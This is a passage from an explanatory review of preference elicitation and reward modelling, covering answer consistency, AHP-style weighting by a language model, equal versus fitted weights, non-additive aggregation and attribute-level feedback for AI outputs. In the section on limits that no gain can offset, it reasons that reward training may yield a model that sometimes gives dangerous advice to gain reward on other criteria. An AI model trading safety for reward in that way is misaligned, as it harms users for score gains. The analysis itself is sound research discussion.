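Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main cause of changed answers. On one of the divisive pairs, people spent an average of 13.7 seconds when they departed from their usual answer and 9.1 seconds when they kept to it. Boerstler and colleagues also estimated each person's weights and found that answers changed more when those weights gave the two patients similar scores. The Bradley–Terry model predicts this pattern even if a person's weights never change, because nearly equal scores make either choice about equally likely. A changed answer is therefore weak evidence of changed weights when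 the scores are close.

To examine the weights more directly, the researchers fitted a separate statistical model to each session of about 60 choices. Two models of the same person agreed on 80% of all possible pairs of patients, only slightly more than the 73% for models of different people. About half of the disagreement between models of the same person may come from having too few choices to fit a precise model, rather than from inconsistency. When the researchers simulated people who applied fixed rules without error, models of the same simulated person still agreed on only 89% of pairs.

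In a larger study of choices about which patient should receive a kidney, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, analysed answers from 404 people who completed three to five sessions. On average, people changed their answer to a repeated pair of patients 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. Answers were most stable when one patient was better on seven features and the other on only one, and less stable when the advantages were evenly split. The instability also made people harder to predict. One type of AI model had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for participants whose answers and fitted models both changed most than for the most stable participants.

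These studies described each patient in a short list of features. AI responses take longer to read and compare, and the best direct evidence on them comes from a small sample. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared two responses to a query from their own ChatGPT history. Only one response drew on stored information about the person. Ten participants returned three days later and repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices.

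Participants preferred the same response both times in 51 of the 75 comparisons (68.0%). Agreement was 73.9% when the first answer had been "much better" and 58.6% when it had been "slightly better", but with so few comparisons this difference could easily be due to chance. The remaining 32% may include answers of "about the same" as well as reversals.

An agreement rate of 68% implies less error per answer than one might think. Suppose each answer matches the person's settled preference with probability p, the two answers are independent, and there are no ties. They agree if both are right or both are wrong:

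p² + (1 − p)² = 0.68

The solution is p = 0.8, so one answer in five is wrong, not one in three. Asking three times and taking the majority answer would raise the proportion correct to 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2, or about 90%. This works only if people have a settled preference and don't just repeat the answer they remember.

The 86% to 88% in the kidney study is the share of answers that match a person's more frequent choice, which can't fall below 50%, so it isn't directly comparable with the 68%. The averages and spreads that Boerstler and colleagues report imply that two randomly chosen answers by the same person to a divisive pair would agree about 80% of the time. The choices between AI responses still look less stable, but with only ten participants the size of the gap is uncertain.

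After this check, the researchers used only "much better" preferences to develop and test their reward model. This gives cleaner data but leaves out difficult choices, which Boerstler and colleagues point out are the most informative about where a person's preference switches. If a response is much better in every way, choosing it doesn't show how many useful steps are worth one warning.

Rating scales can make people look more consistent than choices do. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale. When they rated the same pair again after a long delay, with the order reversed, every new rating was within one point of the old one. One point is a generous margin, though. These annotators were rating similarity, but on a five-point preference scale the same shift could turn "slightly better" into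 "about the same". Although each annotator was consistent, different annotators agreed rather poorly on how similar the responses were in meaning.

### What to do with conflicting answers

The simplest response to a conflict is to show it to the person and ask again. Asking "Are you sure?" immediately after an answer seems to achieve little. When Boerstler and colleagues asked participants to confirm each choice of patient, participants went back in less than 2% of trials, even on pairs where their answers changed much more often between sessions. Showing people two conflicting answers side by side gives them more to think about, but they may change whichever answer is easiest to change. Someone who gave the ordered answers in the AHP example could pass the check by raising the last ratio to 5, even if that ratio was right and the other two were too high.

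Averaging several answers reduces random error, but not errors the answers share. For ratios, the geometric mean is the natural choice because it treats "twice as much" and "half as much" as equally far from equal.

An analyst can also estimate the error with a statistical model. Anderson and Hobbs (2002), in *Using a Bayesian Approach to Quantify Scale Compatibility Bias*, did this for scale compatibility, the extra weight that people give to the attribute in whose units they answer. They asked fisheries experts with management responsibilities around Lake Erie to make trade-offs. Their model treats each answer as the sum of three parts:

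log(stated ratio) = log(true ratio) + bias + random error

Suppose our developer answers one trade-off question in percentage points of accuracy and another in useful steps. The first answer overweights accuracy and implies that completeness is worth 0.5 times as much as accuracy. The second overweights completeness and implies a ratio of 0.72. If the bias is equally strong in both directions and there is no random error, the true ratio is √(0.5 × 0.72) = 0.6, and each answer is off by a factor of 1.2.

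Real answers also contain random error, so Anderson and Hobbs estimated a range of plausible values for each weight and each person's bias. In most cases the bias was large and in the expected direction. The method needs questions that bias the answers in opposite directions. If the developer had answered only in percentage points, no model could have shown whether accuracy really mattered that much.

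Preventing conflicts may be better than repairing them. Anderson and Clemen (2013), in *Toward an Improved Methodology to Construct and Reconcile Decision Analytic Preference Judgments*, had people apply a given set of values in unrelated exercises, then practise on a familiar decision before tackling the real one. Two oyster habitat managers tried this, and their weights appeared free of the prominence effect. This shows that the procedure is workable, but two participants are too few to show how often it succeeds.

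A person's answers may conflict because the person has learned something, but all these remedies assume that conflicting answers contain errors. In interviews about kidney allocation, *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) found that some people changed their minds about whether a feature mattered while explaining their reasons, including two who did so about whether a patient's dependents should count. Averaging such a person's early and late answers would mix a considered view with one the person has abandoned.

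Some participants in a study by Keswani and colleagues relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case their later answers are the better guide. They may equally have become tired and started taking shortcuts, which would make the earlier answers more reliable. Choices alone can't show which happened, so the researchers recommend also asking people for their reasons.

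### A language model that revises its own comparisons

In *Not All Criteria Matter*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026) apply AHP's check to rubrics, with a language model making the comparisons instead of a person. Their method, importance-aware criteria weighting, gives the model a user's prompt and the full rubric. For every pair of criteria, the model chooses the one that should carry more weight, or neither. It compares each pair twice, with the order of the two criteria swapped. If it chooses the same criterion both times, that criterion counts as α times as important as the other, where α is a fixed number greater than 1. Otherwise the two count as equal.

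The principal eigenvector of these ratios gives the weights. If the consistency ratio (CR) is above a chosen limit, the model compares all the pairs again, this time given its earlier answers and reasons. The new answers replace the old ones only if they have a lower CR.

With a fixed α, even a perfect ranking of three or more criteria is inconsistent, like the ordered answers in the AHP example. With α at 5, three criteria in a clear order have a CR of 0.25. Yang and colleagues recognise this, so they treat CR as a relative sign of contradictions and don't require it to be near zero.

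The weights were tested on six benchmarks, each consisting of pairs of responses with one labelled as better. GPT-4.1 compared the criteria, and a second model judged whether each response met them. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which the weighted score favoured the response labelled as better. The two partial versions come from an ablation study.

| Benchmark | Equal weights | Model states weights directly | All pairs in one query, with revision | Separate pairs, no revision | Full method |
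|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RubricBench | 77.1 | 77.8 | 78.2 | 79.0 | 79.5 |
| ResearchQA | 58.3 | 58.9 | 59.2 | 60.7 | 61.2 |
| JudgeBench | 76.2 | 77.0 | 75.8 | 78.3 | 78.3 |
| RM-Bench (chat) | 74.0 | 73.1 | 74.7 | 75.8 | 76.9 |
| RewardBench (hard chat) | 80.5 | 80.2 | 80.3 | 80.4 | 81.8 |
| RewardBench 2 (precise instructions) | 72.0 | 72.3 | 75.5 | 75.2 | 76.2 |

The full method beat equal weights on every benchmark. Yang and colleagues report gains of up to 5.79%, a relative figure for the last row, where accuracy rose by 4.2 percentage points. The average gain was 2.6 points. They chose α and the CR limit separately for each benchmark, which may have inflated the results somewhat, although accuracy changed little once α was at least 2.

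Most of the gain came from comparing the pairs separately, which beat equal weights by an average of 1.9 points without revision. Revision added about three quarters of a point on average, but it made no difference on JudgeBench and accounted for the whole gain on the hard chat questions. Asking the model to state all the weights directly was only 0.2 points better than equal weights on average, so many narrow questions about importance worked better for this model than one broad one.

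The experiment doesn't show that consistency itself caused the improvement from revision. The model reconsidered every pair, not just those in conflict, with its earlier reasons available. A second look might have helped without any consistency check. The rule for accepting revisions would also accept equal weights as an improvement if the model answered "neither" to every pair the second time, because CR would fall to 0.

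Some of the gain probably comes from handling duplicate criteria rather than from judging importance. The instructions tell the model to rank a duplicate below a specific, unique requirement. A competing method that only reduces the weight of overlapping criteria beat equal weights by 1.7 points on average.

The instructions also define importance better than a bare importance question does, because they state that a response must lose more credit for failing a more important criterion. This brings the question closer to swing weighting. But, as in *Focal Reward*, the model doesn't receive the candidate responses, so it can't estimate how serious a typical failure is.

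The weights also helped in training. Yang and colleagues trained a small model on rewards from the rubrics and measured how often its answers beat reference answers, after adjusting for length. The rate rose from 16.7% before training to 19.1% with equal weights and 23.5% with the full method. GPT-4.1 both supplied the weights and judged the answers, so part of the advantage may reflect its own weighting of the criteria. The researchers also did not compare the weights with any that people had stated.

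The method needs n(n − 1) queries for n criteria, or 90 for a rubric of ten, and a revision doubles that. The number of queries doesn't depend on the number of responses, because the same weights apply to every response to a prompt.

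## When do weight errors change the choice, and when does a weighted sum fail?

Even the best weights that Yang and colleagues tested beat equal weights by only a few percentage points. One likely reason is that in many pairs of responses, the same response wins whatever the weights. An error in a weight matters only if it changes which option scores highest, which depends on the options as well as the size of the error.

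### Two pairs of responses

Suppose a developer scores responses only on accuracy, with weight w, and completeness, with weight 1 − w. One response scores 0.9 on accuracy and 0.8 on completeness, and another scores 0.6 and 0.5. The first response's weighted sum is higher by 0.3w + 0.3(1 − w) = 0.3 for any w. In decision analysis, the first response is said to dominate the second because it is at least as good on every attribute and better on at least one. Dominance may partly explain why different methods so often agreed on the best job in Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen's experiment.

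Now take a pair in which the attributes conflict:

| Weights for accuracy and completeness | Accurate response (0.9, 0.3) | Complete response (0.5, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.72 | 0.59 |

The accurate response leads by 0.4w − 0.5(1 − w) = 0.9w − 0.5, which is zero when w is 0.56. An error reverses the choice only if it moves the weight across that point. In the earlier examples, weights were pulled towards equal weights by 0.4. That pull would turn a true weight of 0.7 into 0.62, and the accurate response would still be chosen. It reverses the choice only for true weights between 0.56 and 0.59, where the two responses' true scores differ by at most 0.03. Equal weights reverse the choice for every true weight above 0.56. When the true weight is 0.7, they select a response whose true score is 0.13 lower.

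### The case for equal weights

The psychologist Robyn Dawes argued in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) that weights seldom need much care. His evidence came mainly from a 1974 review he wrote with Corrigan, which compared ways of predicting an outcome from a set of scores. The table gives the correlations between predictions and outcomes.

| Outcome | People's judgments | Additive model of those judgments | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression weights, tested on new cases |
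|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis of psychiatric patients | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Illinois students' grades, judged by students there | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades, judged by students in Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | – |

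Dawes and Corrigan drew 10,000 sets of random weights per example, fixing only the direction in which each score should count. On average, these did at least as well as the people. Equal weights did better than the people in every example, and better than regression in three of the four examples that allow a comparison. Regression did better on the psychiatric patients, where it had 861 cases from which to estimate 11 weights. Dawes says that regression needs 15 or 20 cases per weight before it beats equal weights on new cases. By that rule, fitting weights to 89 criteria, as many as Gaebler and colleagues used, would take well over a thousand judgments.

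Equal weights do well because different weighted sums of the same scores tend to resemble one another. McClelland (1978), in *Equal versus Differential Weighting for Multiattribute Decisions*, gives a formula for two attributes with equally spread values. If r is the correlation between the attributes and w the true weight of one of them, equal-weight scores and correct scores have a correlation of

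√[(1 + r) / (2 − 4w(1 − w)(1 − r))]

For true weights of 0.75 and 0.25, this gives:

| Correlation between the attributes | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.75 | −0.93 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between equal-weight and correct scores | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.36 |

The case for equal weights therefore depends on the attributes not conflicting much, their scales being comparable, and more of each attribute always being better (or always worse) whatever the levels of the others. Most of this evidence concerns predicting outcomes such as grades, but when Schoemaker and Waid predicted people's own preferences between college applicants, equal weights did clearly worse than elicited ones.

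### Conflict among the best options

McClelland objects that choosing between serious candidates nearly always means trading one attribute against another. People can reject a dominated option without a formula, and among the remaining options, any that is better on one of two attributes must be worse on the other. For what McClelland considers typical problems, the correlation between the two attributes is then between −0.7 and −1. At −0.93, ignoring the less important attribute produces scores closer to the correct ones than equal weights do, provided the more important attribute's true weight is above 0.58.

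These correlations make equal weights look worse than they are, because the aim is to choose a good option, not to reproduce every score. In one of McClelland's typical problems, the options lie along a quarter circle, x₁² + x₂² = 1, which gives the correlation of −0.93 between the attributes. With true weights of 0.75 and 0.25, the best option on this curve is worth 0.79. Equal weights choose the middle of the curve, which is worth 0.71. This loss of 0.08 is smaller than the correlation of 0.36 between the equal-weight and true scores suggests.

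Both sides of this argument cite a 1974 dispute over police bullets in Denver. The police wanted a bullet more likely to stop an attacker, and opponents feared that it would cause worse injuries. Hammond and Adelman asked ballistics experts to rate bullets on stopping effectiveness, serious injury and danger to bystanders. The policymakers could not agree on weights, so Hammond and Adelman suggested equal ones. They found a bullet better than the existing one in all three respects, and the city adopted it.

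Dawes presents this as a success for equal weights, but the new bullet dominated the old one, so any weights would have shown that it was better. According to a footnote, only eight bullets were undominated, and any weights would have picked one of them. But McClelland reports a correlation of −0.98 between stopping effectiveness and avoiding injury, so different weights could easily have led to a different bullet among those eight.

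Newman (1976), in *Differential Weighting in Multi-Attribute Utility Measurement*, gives an example in which the weights change the choice. The Automobile Club of Southern California had scored 24 cars on 11 attributes, some of which conflicted, such as fuel economy and acceleration. Three weighting schemes led to three different choices of best car. Newman agrees with Dawes that equal weights are good enough when attributes don't conflict.

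### Why training may make weights matter more

Training could produce the same kind of conflict among AI responses, though this is an inference, since none of these studies trained a model. Suppose an early version of a model gives four answers to the bleach question, with these values for accuracy and completeness: (0.2, 0.1), (0.5, 0.4), (0.9, 0.3) and (0.5, 0.8). Weights can change the winner in only two of the six pairs. In the other four, one answer dominates the other. The dominated answer scores lower under any positive weights, so training should make it rarer whichever weights the developer chose. If the first two answers disappear, the remaining pair is the one from the earlier table, where the winner depends on the weights.

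Training may also have the opposite effect. If it pushes the model towards one favoured mix of accuracy and completeness, the later answers may hardly differ. Careless mistakes can also lower both attributes, which would keep them positively correlated. A developer could find out which effect occurs in a particular model by comparing the correlations between attribute scores early and late in training.

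### Preferential independence

Better weights will not help if the developer's values don't fit a weighted sum. Two attributes are preferentially independent of the others if a person's preferences between options that differ only on those two don't depend on the levels the options share on the rest. With three attributes, the first two are preferentially independent of the third if the person prefers (x, y, z) to (x′, y′, z) exactly when they prefer (x, y, z′) to (x′, y′, z′). An additive model of three or more attributes requires every pair to be preferentially independent of the others.

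To test preferential independence in the bleach example, the analyst describes two responses. Response P has four useful steps, and 90% of its statements are correct. Response Q has ten useful steps, and 80% of its statements are correct. The analyst says that both responses warn against mixing bleach with other cleaners, and the developer prefers Q. The analyst then says that neither response gives this warning. If the developer now prefers P, because factual errors are more dangerous to a user who hasn't been warned, preferential independence fails. No weights can reproduce both preferences, because the value of the warning cancels out of each comparison.

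One reversal may be a slip, so the analyst should repeat the question and try other pairs and levels. A more drastic failure occurs when completeness changes from a merit to a fault. If both responses tell the user to add ammonia, the developer may prefer the one with fewer steps, because incomplete instructions are harder to follow. This change also breaks one of the conditions for equal weights.

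In *Value-focused modelling to generate alternatives*, Bergup, Finke and colleagues (2026) used a simplified test in interviews with 11 stakeholders about a German university's future energy supply. They described hypothetical options that did well on different objectives and asked whether the stakeholders found them equally good. The stakeholders largely rejected what an additive model implied, because they would not let good performance on one objective fully make up for poor performance on another.

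### Do people add?

In *Analyzing the Expert Judge*, Slovic (1968) had two stockbrokers rate 128 hypothetical companies. One of the brokers had chosen the 11 attributes that described each company, such as its earnings trend and the volume of shares traded. Each attribute had two levels. The design let Slovic separate the effect of each attribute from interactions, in which the effect of one attribute depends on the level of another.

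Interactions accounted for 7% of the variance in one broker's ratings and 5% in the other's, while the separate attributes accounted for 72% and 80%. But when Slovic added up the sizes of the effects, interactions made up 27% and 19% of the total. The figures differ because variance depends on the square of an effect, so an effect 0.3 times as large as another contributes only 0.09 times as much variance. Supporters and critics of additive models can therefore both cite these ratings by choosing different measures.

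Some of these interactions were probably due to chance. The 11 attributes form 55 pairs, so testing each pair at the 5% level would produce nearly three significant interactions on average, even if a broker simply added up the attributes' separate effects. However, two interactions involving trading volume had almost the same form for both brokers, whose ratings otherwise agreed poorly. One broker explained that heavy trading is a good sign when a share price is rising, because many people are buying, and a bad sign when it is falling, because everyone is selling. This explanation is sensible, although the broker had already seen the pattern on a graph and may have been rationalising.

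In *Multiattribute judgment*, Birnbaum (2021) asked 104 students in late 2020 to rate how likely they would be to accept imaginary Covid-19 vaccines that differed in price, risk and effectiveness. The 119 descriptions covered each attribute alone, every pair, and all three together.

If people add up the attributes, cutting the price from $10,000 to $20 should raise the rating by the same amount whether or not they know anything else about the vaccine. But each attribute had a larger effect alone than with the other two for at least 86 of the 104 students, which suggests that they were averaging. The difference doesn't matter if every response has a score on every attribute, because an average with fixed weights is then a weighted sum. It would matter if some responses had more scores than others, since a mildly good extra score can lower an average but not a sum.

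A second result does contradict the weighted sum. The worst attribute of a vaccine received extra weight, at the expense of the best one. Birnbaum fitted this model:

judgment = weighted average − 0.21 × (highest value − lowest value)

When 83 students rated vaccines, they gave extra weight to whichever attribute was worst. Effectiveness had a weight of 0.38 when its value was between those of the other two attributes, 0.59 when it was the worst and 0.17 when it was the best. A vaccine with a terrible risk therefore got a low rating almost regardless of its other features.

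The students may have added in their heads but used the rating scale unevenly. Birnbaum answers this objection with earlier experiments in which people judged how likeable somebody was from two adjectives. The same pattern appeared when participants rated dislike instead of liking, and when they drew lines instead of choosing numbers. Birnbaum also cites more than 40 studies of gambles, some of which asked people simply to choose. These studies report violations of a weighted sum. For example, a prize shared by both gambles should make no difference, but people preferred equal chances of $2, $40 and $44 to equal chances of $2, $10 and $98, and reversed that preference when $108 replaced the $2 in both gambles.

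It is less clear whether people would stand by such interactions. In the ski-trip experiments, people were wrong to give bad features extra weight. The pattern also depends on people's role. People gave more weight to low estimates of a used car's value when they imagined buying it, and to high estimates when they imagined selling it. A labeller who imagines receiving an answer is like the buyer, and may mark it down more for its worst feature than the developer would.

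### Are interactions worth keeping?

Holistic judgments can capture this interaction without anyone having to foresee it or put it into words. A labeller who compares P and Q as wholes can care more about accuracy when the warning is missing, and a reward model can learn this from enough choices. Separate scores combined with fixed weights can't represent it, because accuracy gets the same weight whether or not the warning is present.

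Defenders of additive models reply that whole judgments contain noise as well as interactions, and that removing both usually helps. In all five examples in the table from Dawes and Corrigan's review, additive models of people's judgments kept only the judges' weights, yet on average predicted the outcome better than the judges did. If the interactions in their judgments had contained much useful information, dropping them should have made the predictions worse.

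Dawes knew of one published exception, in which 43 loan officers predicted which firms would go bankrupt. The officers were right about 74% of the time, and the models of their judgments were right 72% of the time. But some of the financial ratios had very skewed distributions, and after another researcher rescaled them, 72% of the models did better than the officers they were based on. The original models apparently did worse because their value functions had the wrong shape, not because they left out an interaction.

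The experimenters calculated each ellipse's value as xy + yz + xz, where x, y and z were its size, elongation and greyness. This formula contains only interactions, yet the simple sum x + y + z had a correlation of 0.97 with it. A sum can closely approximate an interaction over a wide variety of options.

An additive model is less accurate among options that are close competitors. For example, two ellipses with values of (0.9, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.4, 0.35, 0.35) both add up to 1.1, but the experimenters' formula gives 0.19 for the lopsided one and 0.40 for the balanced one. High average accuracy can also hide rare failures. If one response in a thousand recommends ammonia, an additive model that handles that response badly will still predict nearly all of the choices.

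### Other ways of combining attributes

Many alternatives to the weighted sum exist, but most applied work still uses additive functions, as Reichert, Niederberger and colleagues (2019) observe in *The need for unconventional value aggregation techniques*. They suggest this is because additive functions are simple, need the fewest questions and come with ready-made software.

The multilinear form adds a term for each combination of attributes. For two attributes it is

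v = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + w₁₂v₁v₂

When w₁₂ is positive, each attribute is worth more when the other is good. Including every interaction requires 15 weights for four attributes and 31 for the five in HelpSteer2, so a developer would want to include only the interactions they have some reason to expect.

The multiplicative form, v₁^w₁ × v₂^w₂ × …, needs no extra weights and gives an option no value at all if any attribute has a value of 0. Bergup and colleagues use the weighted power mean, which includes both the sum and the product:

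V = (w₁v₁^γ + w₂v₂^γ + … + wₙvₙ^γ)^(1/γ)

When γ is 1, this is the weighted sum. As γ falls, poor values count for more, and as it approaches 0 the result approaches the product. Bergup and colleagues set γ at 0.2 to reflect their stakeholders' answers. The table compares a lopsided response with a balanced one on two equally weighted attributes.

| Rule | Lopsided response (0.9, 0.3) | Balanced response (0.55, 0.55) |
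|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum (γ = 1) | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Power mean with γ = 0.2 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Product (γ = 0) | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Birnbaum's model, with 0.21 as above | 0.47 | 0.55 |
| Worst attribute only | 0.30 | 0.55 |

The power mean and the product favour balance, but they can't represent the developer whose choice between P and Q depends on the warning. The logarithm of a product is a sum, and a power mean with a positive γ ranks options in the same order as the sum of the terms wᵢvᵢ^γ. Both therefore satisfy preferential independence when no value is 0. If the stakeholders' trade-offs between two objectives depended on a third, a multilinear model could capture that, but changing γ would not.

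The choice of rule can matter a good deal. Menzies, Saint-Hilary and Mozgunov (2021), in *A Comparison of Various Aggregation Functions in Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis*, applied four rules to a trial of antidepressants, using one benefit and three side effects. With equal weights, the probability that fluoxetine was better overall than a placebo was 7% under the weighted sum and 37% under the product. The placebo did worse under the product because that rule heavily penalises options with little benefit, even if they have few side effects. Raising the benefit's weight from 0.25 to 0.58 had an even larger effect, increasing the probability under the weighted sum from 7% to 67%.

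The bottom of each scale also matters much more in a product. Menzies and colleagues gave a value of 0 to a treatment that helped 20% of patients, so the placebo, which helped 37%, had a value of 0.28. If the scale had started at 0%, the placebo's value would have been 0.46 and its penalty smaller. An analyst can make up for such a change in a weighted sum by adjusting the weights, but in a product it changes the trade-offs. The bleach scales would be useless in a product, because a response with three warnings has a safety value of 0 and would score 0 overall, although it gives the gravest warning.

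### Limits that no gain can offset

Perhaps some harms should not be traded off at all. A developer might decide that no amount of accuracy or completeness makes up for instructions that produce poisonous gas. A weighted sum can violate such a limit. *Rubrics as Rewards* gives 0.9 points for avoiding a pitfall and 1.0 for meeting an Essential criterion, so meeting one Essential criterion more than makes up for falling into one pitfall.

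A large enough weight can enforce a limit in a single comparison. If avoiding poisonous gas is a yes-or-no criterion with a weight of 0.6, a response that avoids it scores at least 0.6 and one that doesn't scores at most 0.4. But training increases the average reward over many responses. A model that gives the dangerous advice in 1% of its answers loses 0.006 in average reward, which it can recover by raising its average value on the other criteria by 0.015. Training may therefore produce a model that sometimes gives the dangerous advice in exchange for gains on the other criteria.

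When choosing among finished responses, a developer can avoid this by discarding those that break the limit before adding up scores. In training, the developer could cap how often the model breaks the limit and enforce that cap separately from the reward. Both approaches depend on detecting violations correctly, because a false alarm eliminates a response however good it is. The limit also needs careful wording, since a rule that rejects every response mentioning bleach and ammonia together would also reject a warning never to mix them.

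## What happens when AI feedback is collected attribute by attribute?

Most participants in the experiments so far judged jobs, cars or imaginary trips. A smaller set of studies collected judgments of AI outputs one attribute at a time, from both people and AI judges. These studies measured how well judges agreed with one another, or how well a model predicted their choices. None compared a labeller's weights with a set known to be correct.

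### Scoring five qualities before choosing

Quan (2024) reports an early test with text in *DMoERM*. Three annotators compared pairs of AI responses to writing requests. Quan divided 200 pairs at random into two groups. In the first group, the annotators only said which response they preferred. In the second, they scored five qualities (fit with the user's intent, expressiveness, readability, richness of content and logic) before giving an overall preference.

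The annotators agreed more about the five qualities than about the overall preference in the first group. They also agreed more about the overall preference when they had scored the qualities first. Quan puts this gain at 5 percentage points and says the extra questions slowed annotators by only about 10%, because they spent most of their time reading.

A gain of 5 points could easily be chance in an experiment this small. If each group had 100 pairs and the annotators normally agreed 70% of the time, the difference between the groups would have a standard error of about 6.5 points.

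The experiment also tested only part of decomposed elicitation. No formula combined the five scores, so the annotators still made the trade-offs in their heads. Scoring could raise agreement by helping them notice merits and faults they would have missed. It could also raise agreement by leading all three to consider the same five qualities and neglect everything else.

Quan then built a reward model from attributes. For role-play conversations, a model trained on overall preferences ranked 56% of new pairs correctly, while models trained on single attributes ranked 80% to 86% correctly. A small neural network that combined the attributes reached 68% on overall preferences. These figures somewhat overstate the benefit of using attributes. An AI model supplied the attribute labels, and Quan kept only the pairs where it chose the same response after the order was switched, which removes many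 close calls. The combined model also learned from preference data that the first model had not seen. Still, the method beat other reward models trained on the same data by 6 to 8 points, though it produced no weights that a developer could read.

### When more detail did not help

Collins, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down*, got a less encouraging result with AI-generated images. People had rated about 5,000 images from 1 to 4 for how satisfied they would be using them for purposes such as a phone background. The researchers trained one reward model directly on the average ratings. They trained others first to predict up to 12 attributes, such as brightness, distortion and whether the picture contained the right objects, and then to predict the rating from a weighted sum of these.

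The direct model predicted people's ratings of new images better, even though it learned from less information per image. The researchers then had a direct and a two-step model each choose images, and asked people to compare the choices. The direct model's images got 25.6% of the votes and the two-step model's got 24.9%, while the other 49.5% of votes were "unsure". The direct model's advantage in prediction therefore did not lead to images people liked more.

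An AI model had supplied the attribute ratings in this study too, so they may not have matched what people saw. The list of attributes may also have left out what people cared about. To examine the second possibility, Collins and colleagues labeled images good or bad using an invented rule, which checked whether an image was photorealistic, then visually compelling, then chaotic. A two-step model trained on these three attributes did better than a direct model. Adding the other five image attributes made little difference, but a model trained on those five alone did far worse than the direct model.

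Attribute-level feedback thus helped when the list contained the right attributes and did serious harm when it didn't, because no choice of weights can make up for an attribute that nobody scored.

Extra questions also added more time here than in Quan's experiment. The overall comparison took people an average of 53 seconds, and the eight image attributes took between 13 and 56 seconds each, or 186 seconds in total. A likely reason for the difference is that people can take in a picture quickly but have to read a long text before answering even one question about it. The researchers also learned very little from some questions. When people compared how funny images were, they were unsure 98.6% of the time, presumably because hardly any of the images were funny.

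### Separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness

Safe RLHF, a training method that Josef Dai and colleagues published in 2023, uses only two attributes, helpfulness and harmlessness, with separate judgments and a separate model for each. Quan reports that Dai and colleagues also tried training one reward model on both kinds of data, and that it did worse on each.

Labelling each attribute separately preserves information that an overall choice loses. Suppose a user asks how to make a poisonous gas from household chemicals, and a labeller prefers a refusal to a set of clear instructions. The overall choice records only that the labeller preferred the refusal. With separate labels for helpfulness and harmfulness, the developer can see that the instructions were more helpful and more harmful.

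Gaebler and colleagues used PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset that labels helpfulness and safety separately. They selected pairs in which the more helpful response was also the less safe one, and used the prompts to train three language models with different weights on helpfulness. Models with more weight on helpfulness fulfilled more of each request but also did more to enable harm. The labels made it possible to study this trade-off, but somebody still has to decide how much harm a gain in helpfulness can justify.

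### Do judges agree more about attributes?

*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest recent comparison of people's attribute-level and overall judgments. Seven people compared pairs of responses to 23 prompts. For each pair, they said which response was better overall and which had more of each of two or three attributes, such as humour or rigour. The researchers also put 50,013 pairs to 21 AI judges, with questions about 87 attributes.

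| Judges and response pairs | Agreement on the better response | Agreement on attributes |
|---|---|---|
| 21 AI judges, all 50,013 pairs | 74.0% | 88.2% |
| 21 AI judges, the 11,524 most disputed pairs | 49.8% | 84.3% |
| 7 people, all 23 pairs | 62.1% | 92.3% |
| 7 people, the 21 pairs that AI judges disputed | 57.6% | 92.8% |

If all seven people picked a winner each time, 57.6% agreement corresponds to between a 5–2 and a 6–1 split on a typical pair, whereas they were almost unanimous on attributes.

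Much of the gap comes from selection. Cao and colleagues chose most of the pairs because AI judges disagreed about the winner, and they also chose which attributes to ask people about. In the first row of the table, where pairs were not chosen for disagreement, the gap is 14 points instead of 35, but that row covers only AI judges.

The attribute questions were also easier because the AI judges only had to identify which response had more of an attribute, not decide whether more was better. In one example, 19 judges split 8–11 over which of two answers about home workouts was better. Yet all 19 found the second answer more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent verdict found the first more insightful.

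Agreement was much lower on some attributes that strongly influenced the choice. When two AI judges preferred different responses, they agreed on which was more harmful 91.5% of the time, but on which was more factually accurate only 64.2% of the time. A developer who needs reliable accuracy scores can't assume that high average agreement across 87 attributes means high agreement on accuracy.

People who mark students' work sometimes show the opposite pattern. In *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), human raters scored students' written answers on economics and medicine. They disagreed about most of the economics criteria but agreed more about a holistic score. This may be because raters count the same fault against different criteria. If a bleach response doesn't tell the user to open a window, one labeller may mark it down for completeness and another for safety. They would then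 disagree about both attributes but agree about how good the response is.

The formula that combines the scores can also lower agreement. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026) split holistic rubrics into parts and measured how closely AI judges matched people. In one set of tests, GPT-4o's rank correlation with human judgments was 0.54 with a holistic prompt and 0.17 with the split version. The study suggests that complicated prompts and the aggregation method caused the drop. One of its methods ranks a text above another only if it dominates the other, so a disagreement about a single part can change the result of the comparison.

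### Agreement and accuracy about values

Even a large and genuine rise in agreement would not show that the labels describe anyone's values more accurately. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined why annotators disagree, using two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of responses. Preferences diverged on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The researchers read samples of these pairs and classified the likely causes, often more than one per pair. Differences in length were a likely cause in 38% of the sampled MultiPref pairs and 44% of the sampled HelpSteer2 pairs, and errors in a response were a likely cause in 14% and 24%, respectively.

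Zhang and colleagues attribute more than three quarters of the disagreements at least partly to causes such as taste or an ambiguous prompt. For example, when a user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, one response had 356 words and the other had 53, and either could suit a reasonable person. The classification is approximate, because the researchers inferred the causes without asking the annotators and agreed only moderately with each other about them (a kappa of just under 0.6, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

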